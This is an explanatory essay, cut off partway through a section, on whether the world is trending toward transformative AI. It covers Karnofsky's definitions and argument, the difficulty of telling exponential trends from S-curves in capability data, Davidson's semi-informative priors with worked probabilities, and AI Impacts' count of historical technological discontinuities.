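# Is the world trending toward transformative AI? Indicators, base rates, and how to tell a trend from a single jump

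## What would it mean for the world to be trending toward transformative AI?

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on a scale comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters have argued for more than a decade about whether it is coming and how soon. They can't directly measure how close it is, so they use indirect evidence: the test scores of AI systems, the computing power used to train them, the problems AI has solved in mathematics and science, productivity statistics, the history of earlier technologies, and the record of earlier forecasts. An indicator is a quantity that people measure repeatedly because they think it shows progress toward transformative AI. A sudden rise in an indicator may be a one-time jump, the start of faster growth, or ordinary growth that somebody noticed late.

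### What counts as transformative

The term comes from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a label for AI with enormous effects, whether or not it resembles a human mind. His short definition is the one above. His longer one lists three ways for AI to qualify, and any one is enough, so a system can qualify even if it lacks many human abilities. First, AI systems could do, without human help, everything that scientists do in developing a technology that then drives a transition on that scale. Second, they could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 (or more than half of world wages) at roughly the cost of employing people. Third, a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons,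 could drive the transition itself.

Five years later, Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) concentrated on the research route. It introduced PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", meaning AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be a single system, but Karnofsky thought a collection more likely, with many products earning their own revenue until some set of them could do all the research work that used to need a person. He singled out research because of a feedback loop. New ideas come from minds, and the number of human minds grows slowly. If AI can do research, including research on building AI, then new ideas lead to more and better AI, which produces more new ideas.

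These definitions make forecasts hard to score. Karnofsky conceded in 2016 that his short definition leaves a great deal to judgment, that his long one still leaves plenty, and that neither strictly implies the other. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compared four published definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. It is unclear, for example, what would count as "radical" change in welfare, wealth or power, or as "comparable" to the industrial revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser reported that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, in part because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that the change after the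 industrial revolution was far larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

Even the historical comparison is imprecise, though. World output almost tripled between 1760 and 1840, but by the economist Bradford DeLong's estimates it more than tripled between 1940 and 1965 alone. So a critic can ask why the software of the computer age doesn't already count as transformative. The best answer is probably that the industrial revolution changed the rate at which the world changes, and that the new rate lasted. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plotted world output and war-making capacity over four thousand years, and the industrial revolution shows up as a sharp bend, even on axes that compress large numbers. This helps clarify what "transformative" means, but it doesn't provide a numerical threshold for deciding when AI qualifies.

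The definition of PASTA has a gap too, because it does not say how large the speed-up must be. Research might go from 90% automated to 99% over many years while the economy grows at familiar rates. Karnofsky thinks full automation would make progress explosive, but someone could accept the definition and reject that claim.

Tighter definitions have drawbacks. One requires a tenfold acceleration in the growth of the world economy. Statisticians could check that, although attributing it to AI would be harder, but the definition leaves out a world in which AI systems come to make most important decisions while growth stays ordinary. Another requires AI that can replace 99% of fully remote jobs. A forecast of that may depend on the last few jobs, which law or custom reserves for people and hardly anybody cares about. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone instead split the concept into three levels.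 "Narrowly transformative" AI would irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Plain "transformative" AI would change most of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI, which is what Karnofsky meant by the term, would match the agricultural or industrial revolution.

The objection that "transformative AI" is a vague term seems right about dates, since two careful people could watch the same events and disagree by years about when it arrived. The objection is weaker when the question is whether anything on that scale happens this century.

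### Karnofsky's argument of August 2021

Karnofsky's *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021) contrasts transformative AI with things that are easier to forecast. To predict when world population will reach 10 billion, demographers can extend the population curve, because they can directly estimate the quantity they want to predict. Election forecasters have a fixed date, hundreds of polls and a record of how accurate past polls were. Forecasters of transformative AI have none of these advantages, and there is no agreed measure of the "transformativeness of AI" or the "weirdness of the world" that rises a little each year and could be extended to a target.

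Karnofsky did not conclude from this that PASTA is very far off, as some readers would, because he believed that something like it is more or less inevitable if society and computing keep advancing. Human brains are numerous and need no rare materials, so it should eventually be possible to reproduce the important parts of what they do. The rest of his argument depends heavily on this premise, because it is about estimating when PASTA will arrive, not whether it will.

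The capability of AI systems is the obvious trend to plot, but it is hard to extrapolate because AI does not gain abilities in the order people do. Extrapolation would be easier in the scenarios Karnofsky described, where AI passes a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade one, and so on through a PhD to Nobel-worthy work, at regular intervals over decades, or takes over truck driving first, then teaching, then medicine and law, and science last. In fact, computers played superhuman chess in 1997, long before they could reliably tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. Progress might instead follow brain size, from insects to mice to monkeys to humans, in which case AI could match a fourth-grader only near the very end, and that milestone would give almost no warning of transformative AI. Or it might follow how long a task takes a person, starting with one-second tasks, then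 ten-second tasks, and so on. It is hard to know which pattern to expect without having seen AI develop before, just as a child's development would be hard to extrapolate for someone who had never seen one grow up.

He also could not settle the matter by asking specialists which results count. One researcher friend would call a new result huge and another would call it minor. Those who thought transformative AI was near pointed out that systems could already see about as well as people and beat them at almost all strategy games. Those who thought it was far off replied that the same systems needed far more data than a human learner and could not apply what they learned to a slightly different setting. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the two groups disagreed about which measure of progress to track.

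Karnofsky mentioned ordering tasks by length as one more confusing possibility, but forecasters now have a working scale of this kind, which they lacked in 2021. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. This scale measures capability, but it still doesn't show how capability would lead to a transformed world.

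### The water that is not boiling yet

To deal with the lack of a scale, Karnofsky proposed tracking an underlying variable that drives the outcome. For example, if a pot of water has no bubbles but has warmed from 70°F to 150°F, an observer who knows that water boils at 212°F can predict bubbles without having seen a trend in them. For AI, he suggested variables such as the size and cost of models, which seemed to change regularly enough to project.

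He also gave the real example of COVID-19 in January 2020, when there were few cases and fewer deaths, and nothing in daily life suggested that schools would close and hospitals would overflow. The one alarming fact was that case counts were growing exponentially, and some people saw the danger by extending that curve. Similarly, climate scientists make forecasts for 2100 by projecting greenhouse gas emissions, then estimating the resulting temperatures and their consequences. Simply extending the recent rise in temperature would give a milder forecast.

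In each of these cases, people could say in advance roughly what level of the driver would produce what outcome. People have boiled water before, so they know its boiling point. Hospitals could count their beds, and early patients gave doctors a rough idea of what share of the sick would need one. Physics connects emissions to temperature. Forecasters may have no such guide for AI, because nobody has built transformative AI before. They could measure the drivers of AI progress precisely and still not know, even to within a factor of ten, what level would make AI transformative.

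Karnofsky estimated the boiling point and was open about the uncertainty. He relied most on the "biological anchors" forecast, which compares the computation used in AI with that of the brain. His probabilities were spread widely, as they should be when the boiling point is unknown: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. These were close to the results of a 2017 survey of AI researchers. Although he thought PASTA was in some sense inevitable, he left about a one-in-three chance that it would not come this century.

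The epidemic case also shows that a driver can rise fast and still level off short of the point that matters, because epidemics run out of people to infect. Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, noted that modellers often assume early exponential growth, and used simulations to show what happens to forecasts when that assumption is wrong. For the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports that estimates of the final size settled only once the data ran slightly past the turning point. Karnofsky's example still holds, because a warning about hospitals in January 2020 required only a fair chance that growth would last until the beds ran out, not an estimate of the epidemic's final size.

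### Five patterns in one invented series

Suppose a score starts at 1 and doubles every year, and an event happens when it passes 100. The table shows this series next to three variants.

| Year | Steady exponential | Does the steady series trigger the event at 100? | Step | Change of slope | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | no | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | no | 4 | 4 | 3.9 |
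| 3 | 8 | no | 8 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 16 | no | 16 | 16 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 32 | no | 64 | 64 | 24.4 |
| 6 | 64 | no | 128 | 256 | 39.3 |
| 7 | 128 | yes | 256 | 1,024 | 56.4 |
| 8 | 256 | yes | 512 | 4,096 | 72.1 |

*Steady exponential growth* multiplies the score by the same factor every year. A *step* is a one-time jump after which the old rate resumes. Here the score quadruples in year 5 instead of doubling, then doubles each year as before. The old trend would have reached 64 in year 6, so this step is worth one year of progress. A *change of slope* is a lasting change in the rate, here from doubling to quadrupling. In a *threshold crossing*, the score keeps doubling as before, but an event happens for the first time as it goes from 64 to 128. An *S-curve* (also called a sigmoid or logistic curve) grows almost exponentially at first and then flattens toward a ceiling, here 100.

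Chess provides a real example of AI overtaking the best humans in a year of ordinary progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* traces the rating of the best program from 1984 to 2018 and finds fairly regular progress, apart from a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of progress. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the best machine rating passed the best human rating in 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and Garry Kasparov's record was 2851.

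Plotted on an ordinary axis, the steady series looks flat for years and then seems to take off. The take-off is an illusion of scale. If one plots only years 0 to 4, the curve has the same shape and seems to take off around year 3. A logarithmic axis removes the problem by giving equal space to equal *multiples*, so that the distance from 1 to 2 is the same as the distance from 64 to 128. If a score x starts at x₀ and doubles every d years, then after t years

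log₂ x = log₂ x₀ + t/d

which is a straight line with slope 1/d. A step shows up as the same line shifted upward and running parallel to the old one. A change of slope is a kink. The S-curve bends over, and it does so earlier than on an ordinary axis: its yearly gain in points keeps growing until about year 7, but its yearly growth *factor* starts to fall at once, from 1.98 in the first year to 1.44 in the seventh.

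Early data barely distinguish these patterns. In year 5, the step and the change of slope both equal 64. Because the numbers are identical, no statistical method can separate the two until they diverge in year 6. Through year 3, the S-curve stays within 7% of the steady series, a gap that measurement error in most indicators would easily hide.

METR fitted an exponential to its time horizons, which have doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to the 15 leading models in the same data, up to November 2025, and puts the turning point in June 2025. It also models progress as the product of two S-curves, one for base models and one for the newer technique of training models to reason. That model's projection stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens. The single S-curve fits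 the data much more closely than METR's exponential does, but Ge et al. acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. METR minimised errors on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same, while Ge et al. minimised errors in the raw horizon, where the few most recent models are so far above the rest that they almost entirely determine the fit.

Ge and colleagues concluded that data alone cannot rule out either shape. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), a separate reanalysis, reached the same conclusion. That seems the right reading of the data they had. The S-curve argument later appeared at a machine learning conference under a title that makes a stronger claim, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026). Early news from 2026 did not look like a plateau. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher reported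 that forecasts for software engineering made in mid-January already felt much too conservative a month later.

Readers can also infer too much from the S-curve. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, grants that every exponential eventually flattens, since no process can grow forever. But that doesn't establish where the ceiling is. In the table, the ceiling equals the threshold, so the S-curve never reaches it and the event never happens. With a ceiling of 10,000, the S-curve would reach 126 in year 7, against 128 for the steady series, and the event would happen in the same year for both.

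### Three questions that run together

People who ask whether the world is trending toward transformative AI often mean one of three questions, and they use evidence about one to answer another.

One question is whether capability is rising at all, and it is easy to answer. Even Ge and colleagues, who doubt the exponential trend, call the size of recent gains undeniable and dispute only whether they will continue.

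Another question is whether capability is rising *faster*. Evidence of this would be a slope that stays steeper than before, on a scale whose units mean the same thing at the top as at the bottom. The word "accelerating" is ambiguous here. Many people would apply it to the steady series because it gains 1 point in its first year and 128 in its last, even though its slope on a logarithmic axis never changes. A new record score is not evidence of a faster pace, since a steady trend also produces records.

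The last question is whether any of this leads to transformation, and the answer does not follow from the other two. If the invented score doubled every two years instead of every year, it would still pass 100, but in year 14 instead of year 7. If the threshold were ten million, even the series that speeds up would be far below it in year 8. Karnofsky's argument doesn't require acceleration, since his water can heat at a constant rate until it boils. It does require a variable that drives the outcome, growth that lasts long enough, and some idea of where the boiling point is, which has to come from evidence other than the curve.

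## What probability do base rates give before looking at AI itself?

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in a chosen class of past cases. Forecasters who don't know the threshold at which AI becomes transformative can still ask how often anything like transformative AI has happened, or how long comparable projects took. The answer gives them a starting probability (a "prior"), which they then raise or lower using more specific evidence.

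The starting probability matters because evidence only multiplies the existing odds. Suppose a new result is ten times more probable if transformative AI arrives this century than if it doesn't, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 10. Two people who agree on that ratio can still reach very different conclusions. Someone who started at 1 in 1,000 should move to about 1%. Someone who started at 1 in 5, or odds of 1 to 4, should move to odds of 10 to 4, or about 71%.

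The hard part of using base rates is choosing a reference class. Transformative AI is a technology that a research field is trying to build, and such fields often succeed within a century. It is also a change on the scale of agriculture, and history has perhaps two of those. This is the reference class problem. An event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the data don't settle which one to use.

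### Laplace's rule and the first year of AI

The most detailed attempt at a base rate for AI is Open Philanthropy's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021). Davidson asked how likely success should seem in 2021 to someone who had been isolated since 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and whether it had succeeded. He defined success as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. This is a stricter target than transformative AI if AI could be transformative by automating research without matching people at everything else.

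He started from the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for a puzzle about the sun. If you know only that the sun has risen on each of N days, how likely is it to rise tomorrow? Laplace's answer is (N + 1)/(N + 2). In effect, he added two imaginary observations to the record, one sunrise and one failure, and took the fraction of sunrises. For AI the record is all failures. After 64 failed years, from the field's founding in 1956 to the end of 2020, the chance of AGI in the following year is 1/66. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years, to the end of 2036, is

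65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson thought this 20% estimate was far too high. Starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten, which is implausible for an ambitious research project. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of each trial. It falls to 83% if each trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if each lasts a month. Decades of failure lower the estimate, but it starts so high that 20% is still inflated.

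### A less optimistic first trial

His repair was to replace the 50% with a more sensible first-trial probability, f. This is like imagining one success and many failures before the start: 299 of them if f is 1/300. After n real failures,

chance on the next trial = 1/(1/f + n)

and multiplying out the failures, as above, gives

chance of success within the next k trials = k/(1/f + n + k − 1).

By Davidson's count, 2026 is the seventieth failed year. With f = 1/300 and yearly trials, the chance for 2027 is 1/370, and the chance for the ten years from 2027 through 2036 is 10/379, or about 2.6%.

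If the starting yearly chance of AGI, f, is 1/300, seventy years of failure lower it only to 1/370. With that f, AGI had an even chance of taking more than 299 years, so seventy years without it aren't very surprising. Probably the most useful point in Davidson's work is that these failures alone don't justify a very low forecast, though people often argue that success can't be near because AI researchers have tried for so long. Someone who in 2021 put the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% did so mainly by choosing a low f, which means expecting, before anybody had tried, that AGI would take many centuries.

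Davidson used four reference classes to estimate f. The one he trusted most was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. He thought notable mathematical conjectures were the least relevant class, although they had the best data. AI Impacts had found that an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year of research. The third class, past technologies that transformed work and society, gave him an upper limit on f. So did the fourth, transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020, because a large f for all of them would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs per decade.

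The table puts several of his values through the formula with 70 failures.

| Where f comes from | f | Chance in 2027 | Chance from 2027 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious research goals, lower limit | 1/3,000 | 1/3,070 | 0.3% |
| Ambitious research goals, conservative estimate | 1/300 | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| Mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 1/240 | 4.0% |
| Past transformative technologies, upper limit | 1/130 | 1/200 | 4.8% |
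| Ambitious research goals, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 1/120 | 7.8% |
| Laplace's rule | 1/2 | 1/72 | 12% |

The highest estimate is about 40 times the lowest. Davidson preferred values of f between 1/1,000 and 1/100, which give probabilities of 0.9% to 5.6%. The failures matter much more when f is large, and they keep the ten-year probability from exceeding 12.5% for any value of f.

Another choice is how much each failure lowers the estimate. The formula counts one imaginary success along with all the failures. Davidson also considered using half a success, which makes each real failure count double. With f = 1/300, this lowers the chance for 2021 to 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

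### When did the trying start, and what counts as a try?

The start date matters less than one might expect. With f = 1/300, counting from 2000 rather than 1956 raises the 2036 figure from 4.2% to 4.8%. Computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable around 2000. Counting from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have arguably been trying to automate their work since then, cuts the figure to 0.2% if a year in the Bronze Age has the same weight as a year in the 1990s. Davidson instead weighted each year by technological progress, using growth in French income per person as a rough measure. The years before 1956 then came to only 139 trials, and the figure rose to 3.1%.

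The definition of a trial makes more difference. Counting calendar years doesn't account for how fast a field is growing, so Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He treated 4.3% annual growth, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, as normal. Counts of AI papers suggested about 11% for AI. At that rate, each calendar year counts as about two and a half normal years of research, and the probability in the worked example rises from 2.6% to about 5%.

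Defining trials by compute, the amount of calculation used to develop a system, requires more assumptions. Each trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop one AI system. To convert f to this definition, Davidson had to estimate how much compute is equivalent to a given amount of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. Total researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute.

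At that exchange rate, f = 1/300 implies a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived once compute is about 27 tenfold increases above what one dollar bought in 1956. The compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was already nearly 18 tenfold increases above that level. By 2020, AI had therefore covered about two thirds of the distance to a 50% chance when measured in compute, compared with about a fifth when measured in years. Davidson then assumed three to six more tenfold increases by 2036, depending on whether the largest training run would cost $100 million or $100 billion. If those increases come at an even pace, the chance for 2027 to 2036 is about 4% to 8%.

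With f held at 1/300, the probability of AGI within ten years ranges from 2.6% to about 8%, depending only on what counts as a try. But fast growth also lowers the forecast, because every tenfold increase that doesn't produce AGI adds another batch of failed tries.

Davidson's own figures for AGI by 2036, as seen from the start of 2021, were these:

| Trial | Low f | Central f | High f | High f, counting from 2000 |
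|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central and high compute figures are larger partly because he gave half the weight to a late start, which assumes AGI was impossible before a training run could use as much compute as a human brain uses in two weeks. Under that assumption, failures before that point provide no evidence about the chance of later success.

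To combine the versions, he gave 30% weight to each kind of trial and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then shifted weight away from the versions in which AGI by 2020 had been most likely. His central estimate for the probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 (low 1%, high 18%) and 20% by 2100 (low 5%, high 35%). He also calculated that the central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6% if 2025 ended without AGI, which is now the more relevant figure.

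### Is transformative AI too extraordinary to expect?

Many people never choose a value for f because the whole idea strikes them as too wild. Karnofsky said he had the same reaction, and he tried to turn it into numbers in *Forecasting transformative AI*, the essay just before his "trending toward" piece. He pointed out that when people doubt a founder who says their startup will be the next Google, they are relying on a base rate even if they don't mention it. Almost none of the vast number of startups become Google, so the founder has a burden of proof, and its size depends on that base rate.

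The base rate least favourable to transformative AI comes from treating every century as equally likely to be the most important. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is about as long as the past, the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million. By comparison, Karnofsky put the probability that this century is the most important at 15–30%, depending on what "most important" means.

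Karnofsky replied that this century should not be treated as a random draw, because the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history, and programmable computers are less than a century old. If people will found a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries, any given one of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being when it happens. He conceded that this was still about a hundred times lower than his own estimate. Raising the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 15% would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 180, which is a demanding standard for this subject.

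The burden of proof is much lighter if we start from Davidson's figures. Davidson's central estimates for AGI were 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, while Karnofsky's for transformative AI were about 50% and two thirds. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of seven or eight is enough to move from Davidson's estimate to Karnofsky's for either date. This comparison overstates their disagreement a little, since transformative AI might arrive without AGI. Much of the dispute over the burden of proof is therefore about whether to use centuries or research projects as the reference class for AI. Research projects seem better for forecasting when AI will arrive, because they take account of when people started trying. The "most important century" claim also depends on further steps after AI arrives, and it is reasonable to ask for more evidence for those steps.

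### A base rate from two revolutions

The agricultural and industrial revolutions look like the natural reference class, since they define what "transformative" means. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 3,000 centuries, so two revolutions average one per 1,500 centuries, which gives a probability of less than 0.1% for any given century.

That sum leaves out how much shorter the waits between revolutions have become. *AidanGoth's Quick takes* (2023) assumes that each wait is shorter than the last by the same factor. The first wait was about 2,900 centuries and the second about 98, some thirty times shorter, so the third should last about three centuries. The Industrial Revolution began roughly two centuries ago, so the next revolution would be due in about a century, or in about 70 years using the note's more exact figures. The assumption has some basis, since the waits shrink by a constant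 factor in simulations where a revolution takes a certain total number of years of human life and larger populations grow faster.

But the result is sensitive to when the second wait is taken to start. Farming took about 40 centuries to spread. Measuring the wait from the end of that spread instead of the beginning makes it 58 centuries long, and the same arithmetic then puts the next revolution around 1940.

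Davidson used the history more cautiously, to set an upper limit on f. He assumed two transformative events and made the chance of another in any year proportional to that year's technological progress, so modern years count for much more than ancient ones. Because AGI can't be more likely than transformative technology in general, he got f below 1/130. A constant yearly chance of 1/130 would bring a transformation in slightly more than half of all centuries. The same two revolutions can therefore support a figure below 0.1% per century if one spreads them over time, or above 50% if one spreads them over technological progress.

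Karnofsky also considered the objection that the world economy doesn't change that fast. He answered that growth sped up over most of economic history, though not over the last two centuries. More broadly, he criticized any rule that makes people automatically reject wild-sounding claims. Somebody presumably does live in the most important century, and such a rule would lead them to deny it. That is a good reason not to set the prior near zero, though it doesn't show that this century is the most important.

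### How much weight can these numbers bear?

AidanGoth admitted that two cases are too few even to check by eye whether the waits shrink by a constant factor, and that other evidence should far outweigh the result. The reference class may also be wrong. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a forum post, asks whether AI belongs with technological revolutions or with the emergence of a new and smarter species. It adds that, with so few examples and so many differences among them, views about what is changing now could easily outweigh the base rate.

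Davidson's research-project class has more cases, but he built it by listing fields that succeeded, which inflates the success rate. He tried to correct for this, but called all his arguments about f fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more. A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer of his method, thought a "first trial" of AGI was too poorly defined to have a sensible probability, and called the prior useless. That seems too strong, since one can read f = 1/300 as the claim that a serious field had a 25% chance of success within a century, and people can argue about that without picturing a first trial. Still, the resulting estimate depends largely on one's opinion about f.

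The method may also give implausibly high probabilities to other technologies. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the forum post that introduced the work, observed that the same prior should apply to mind reading, or to medicine that extends life faster than people age. Davidson had partly guarded against this with his limit on f for technologies under development. For things like turning lead into gold, he would also use a much earlier start date and a higher chance that the goal is impossible. He didn't claim that the limit was very precise. He wanted somebody to backtest the method on what people in 1920 expected of the twentieth century, which would be a better check.

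Assuming a constant chance per trial makes little difference to the estimate, even though AGI surely requires many steps and could hardly have arrived in 1957. Davidson modeled AGI as independent parts that researchers must all complete, keeping the chance of success in the first century at about 25%. The probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and to 6.9% with a hundred. It rose because success in the early years became very unlikely, so more of that 25% fell in later decades.

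The serious objection to this prior is that it ignores visible progress in AI. Under the formula, a year in which AI learns to do half of all office work lowers the estimate as much as a year in which researchers make no progress. Davidson left progress out on purpose, to see what he could infer from the remaining facts. In 2021 this probably made his near-term figures too high, as he said, because the AI of the time plainly could not run a company or do scientific research. If AI is visibly getting close to doing such work, the same omission makes the figures too low.

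### Letting specific evidence take over

A base rate is useful only when better information is scarce. As Davidson noted, nobody needs one to predict the next iPhone's release once Apple has announced the date. People can forecast the number of transistors on a chip by measuring past progress and extending the trend. A large colony on Mars would have obvious precursors years ahead, so a base rate could at most help predict when those precursors will appear. If AI progress can be measured on a usable scale or has clear precursors, that evidence should count for far more than f.

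How far evidence about AI should shift a base rate depends on its likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence is if AGI is near than if it is still far away. Suppose two people start from Davidson's lowest and highest probabilities of AGI by 2036, 1% and 18%. Evidence with a ratio of 10 moves them to 9% and 69%, so they still disagree widely. A ratio of 100 moves them to 50% and 96%, and a ratio of 1,000 to 91% and more than 99%. A record test score that would have come along either way has a ratio close to 1, so it should barely change anyone's estimate, however impressive it is.

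Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same fact twice. Someone who starts from the compute version of the prior has already counted the growth in training runs and can't use it again to raise the estimate. Similarly, evidence about what AI systems can do in 2026 already includes the fact that they are not AGI, so a forecaster who has studied those systems closely should not then lower the estimate because a seventieth year has passed without AGI.

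## How often has technology jumped ahead of its trend?

Forecasters can also use base rates to judge how abruptly transformative AI might arrive, by counting how often past technologies jumped far ahead of their trends. If such jumps are very rare, a startling AI result is more likely to be ordinary progress that people noticed late, and the indicators should give some warning before anything transformative. If jumps are common, a smooth trend is weaker evidence that AI will not advance suddenly.

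The research group AI Impacts made a large count of such jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it kept extending until 2020. The investigation covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship sizes, building heights, explosives and chess programs. The group calls a jump a discontinuity and measures it by how many years earlier the progress came than it would have on the old trend.

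### Converting a jump into years

For each new record, the researchers estimated the rate of progress up to the previous record. They calculated how many years it would have taken to get from the previous record to the new one at that rate, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. A new record of 800 units adds 200, which would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate. It took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

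For an exponential trend, the calculation uses ratios. If a quantity has been doubling every d years, and the record goes from x to y after t years, then

size of the jump in years = d × log₂(y/x) − t.

Subtracting t keeps progress that only catches up with the trend from counting as a jump. If nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, the jump is zero.

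The answer depends on what the researchers took the old trend to be. They assumed a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly had some other shape, and leaned toward an exponential when unsure. For the rate, they took the average between the first and last points of whichever stretch seemed relevant, rather than fitting a line through all the points. They kept using the old rate after one surprising record, and treated the faster pace as a new trend only after two in a row. This is cruder than a statistical test for breaks, but it is sensible because a single jump and a change of slope look alike at first, as they did with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model in 2026.

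AI Impacts called a jump "moderate" if it equaled 10 to 100 years of progress and "large" if it equaled more. It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that the record clearly broke away from an established trend. Many jumps were not robust. The figures for book production in Western Europe, for example, are 50 or 100 years apart and noisy, so a figure a century ahead of the best-guess curve isn't very surprising. The jump after the invention of the printing press was not much bigger than others in nearby centuries. The press more clearly sped up growth, as the doubling time for books fell from 104 years to 43.

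### Ten jumps of more than a century

Ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

| Year | Event | What improved | Years ahead of the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
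| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range cannon | Altitude of a human-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
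| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | A ceramic superconductor, YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Another 53 events produced smaller or less clear jumps of at least ten years. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump, and only two had more than one. The average trend had a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any given year, yet these jumps accounted for about 14% of its total progress.

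Which of those last two figures to use depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether one indicator will leap next year should start from 0.1%. But transformative AI means reaching some level of progress, and one leap covers many levels. The relevant figure is therefore the chance that a given level arrives in a leap, which *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts at around 14%. The number of indicators people watch also matters, because everybody will hear about the one that leaps. With a hundred indicators, each at 0.1% a year, one should leap about once a decade.

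These figures are all probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They collected about ninety suggestions from acquaintances, questions on Facebook and Quora, and people hoping to earn a bounty. They also searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt shapes. From these they chose cases that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable data. They excluded metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the weekly rate of seltzer deliveries to one street after a household there found a cheaper shop. Still, AI Impacts says the sample is probably heavily skewed, and treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

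Even as upper bounds, these figures are uncertain. The researchers followed some trends for only a short time and may have missed jumps outside that window. Missing records can also make steady progress look sudden. Grace expected that more work might change one or two entries on the list of ten, but said she would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

The jumps also cluster. Four of the ten involve speed across the Atlantic. Jumps of ten years or more were common in what AI Impacts calls product features, which are qualities people want in a product but not its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for the other 22. Six trends that came closer to measuring what a product was for, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, had two jumps between them, neither large.

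### Nuclear weapons

An explosive's "relative effectiveness" is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from roughly 0.5 to 2. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, had a relative effectiveness of around 4,500.

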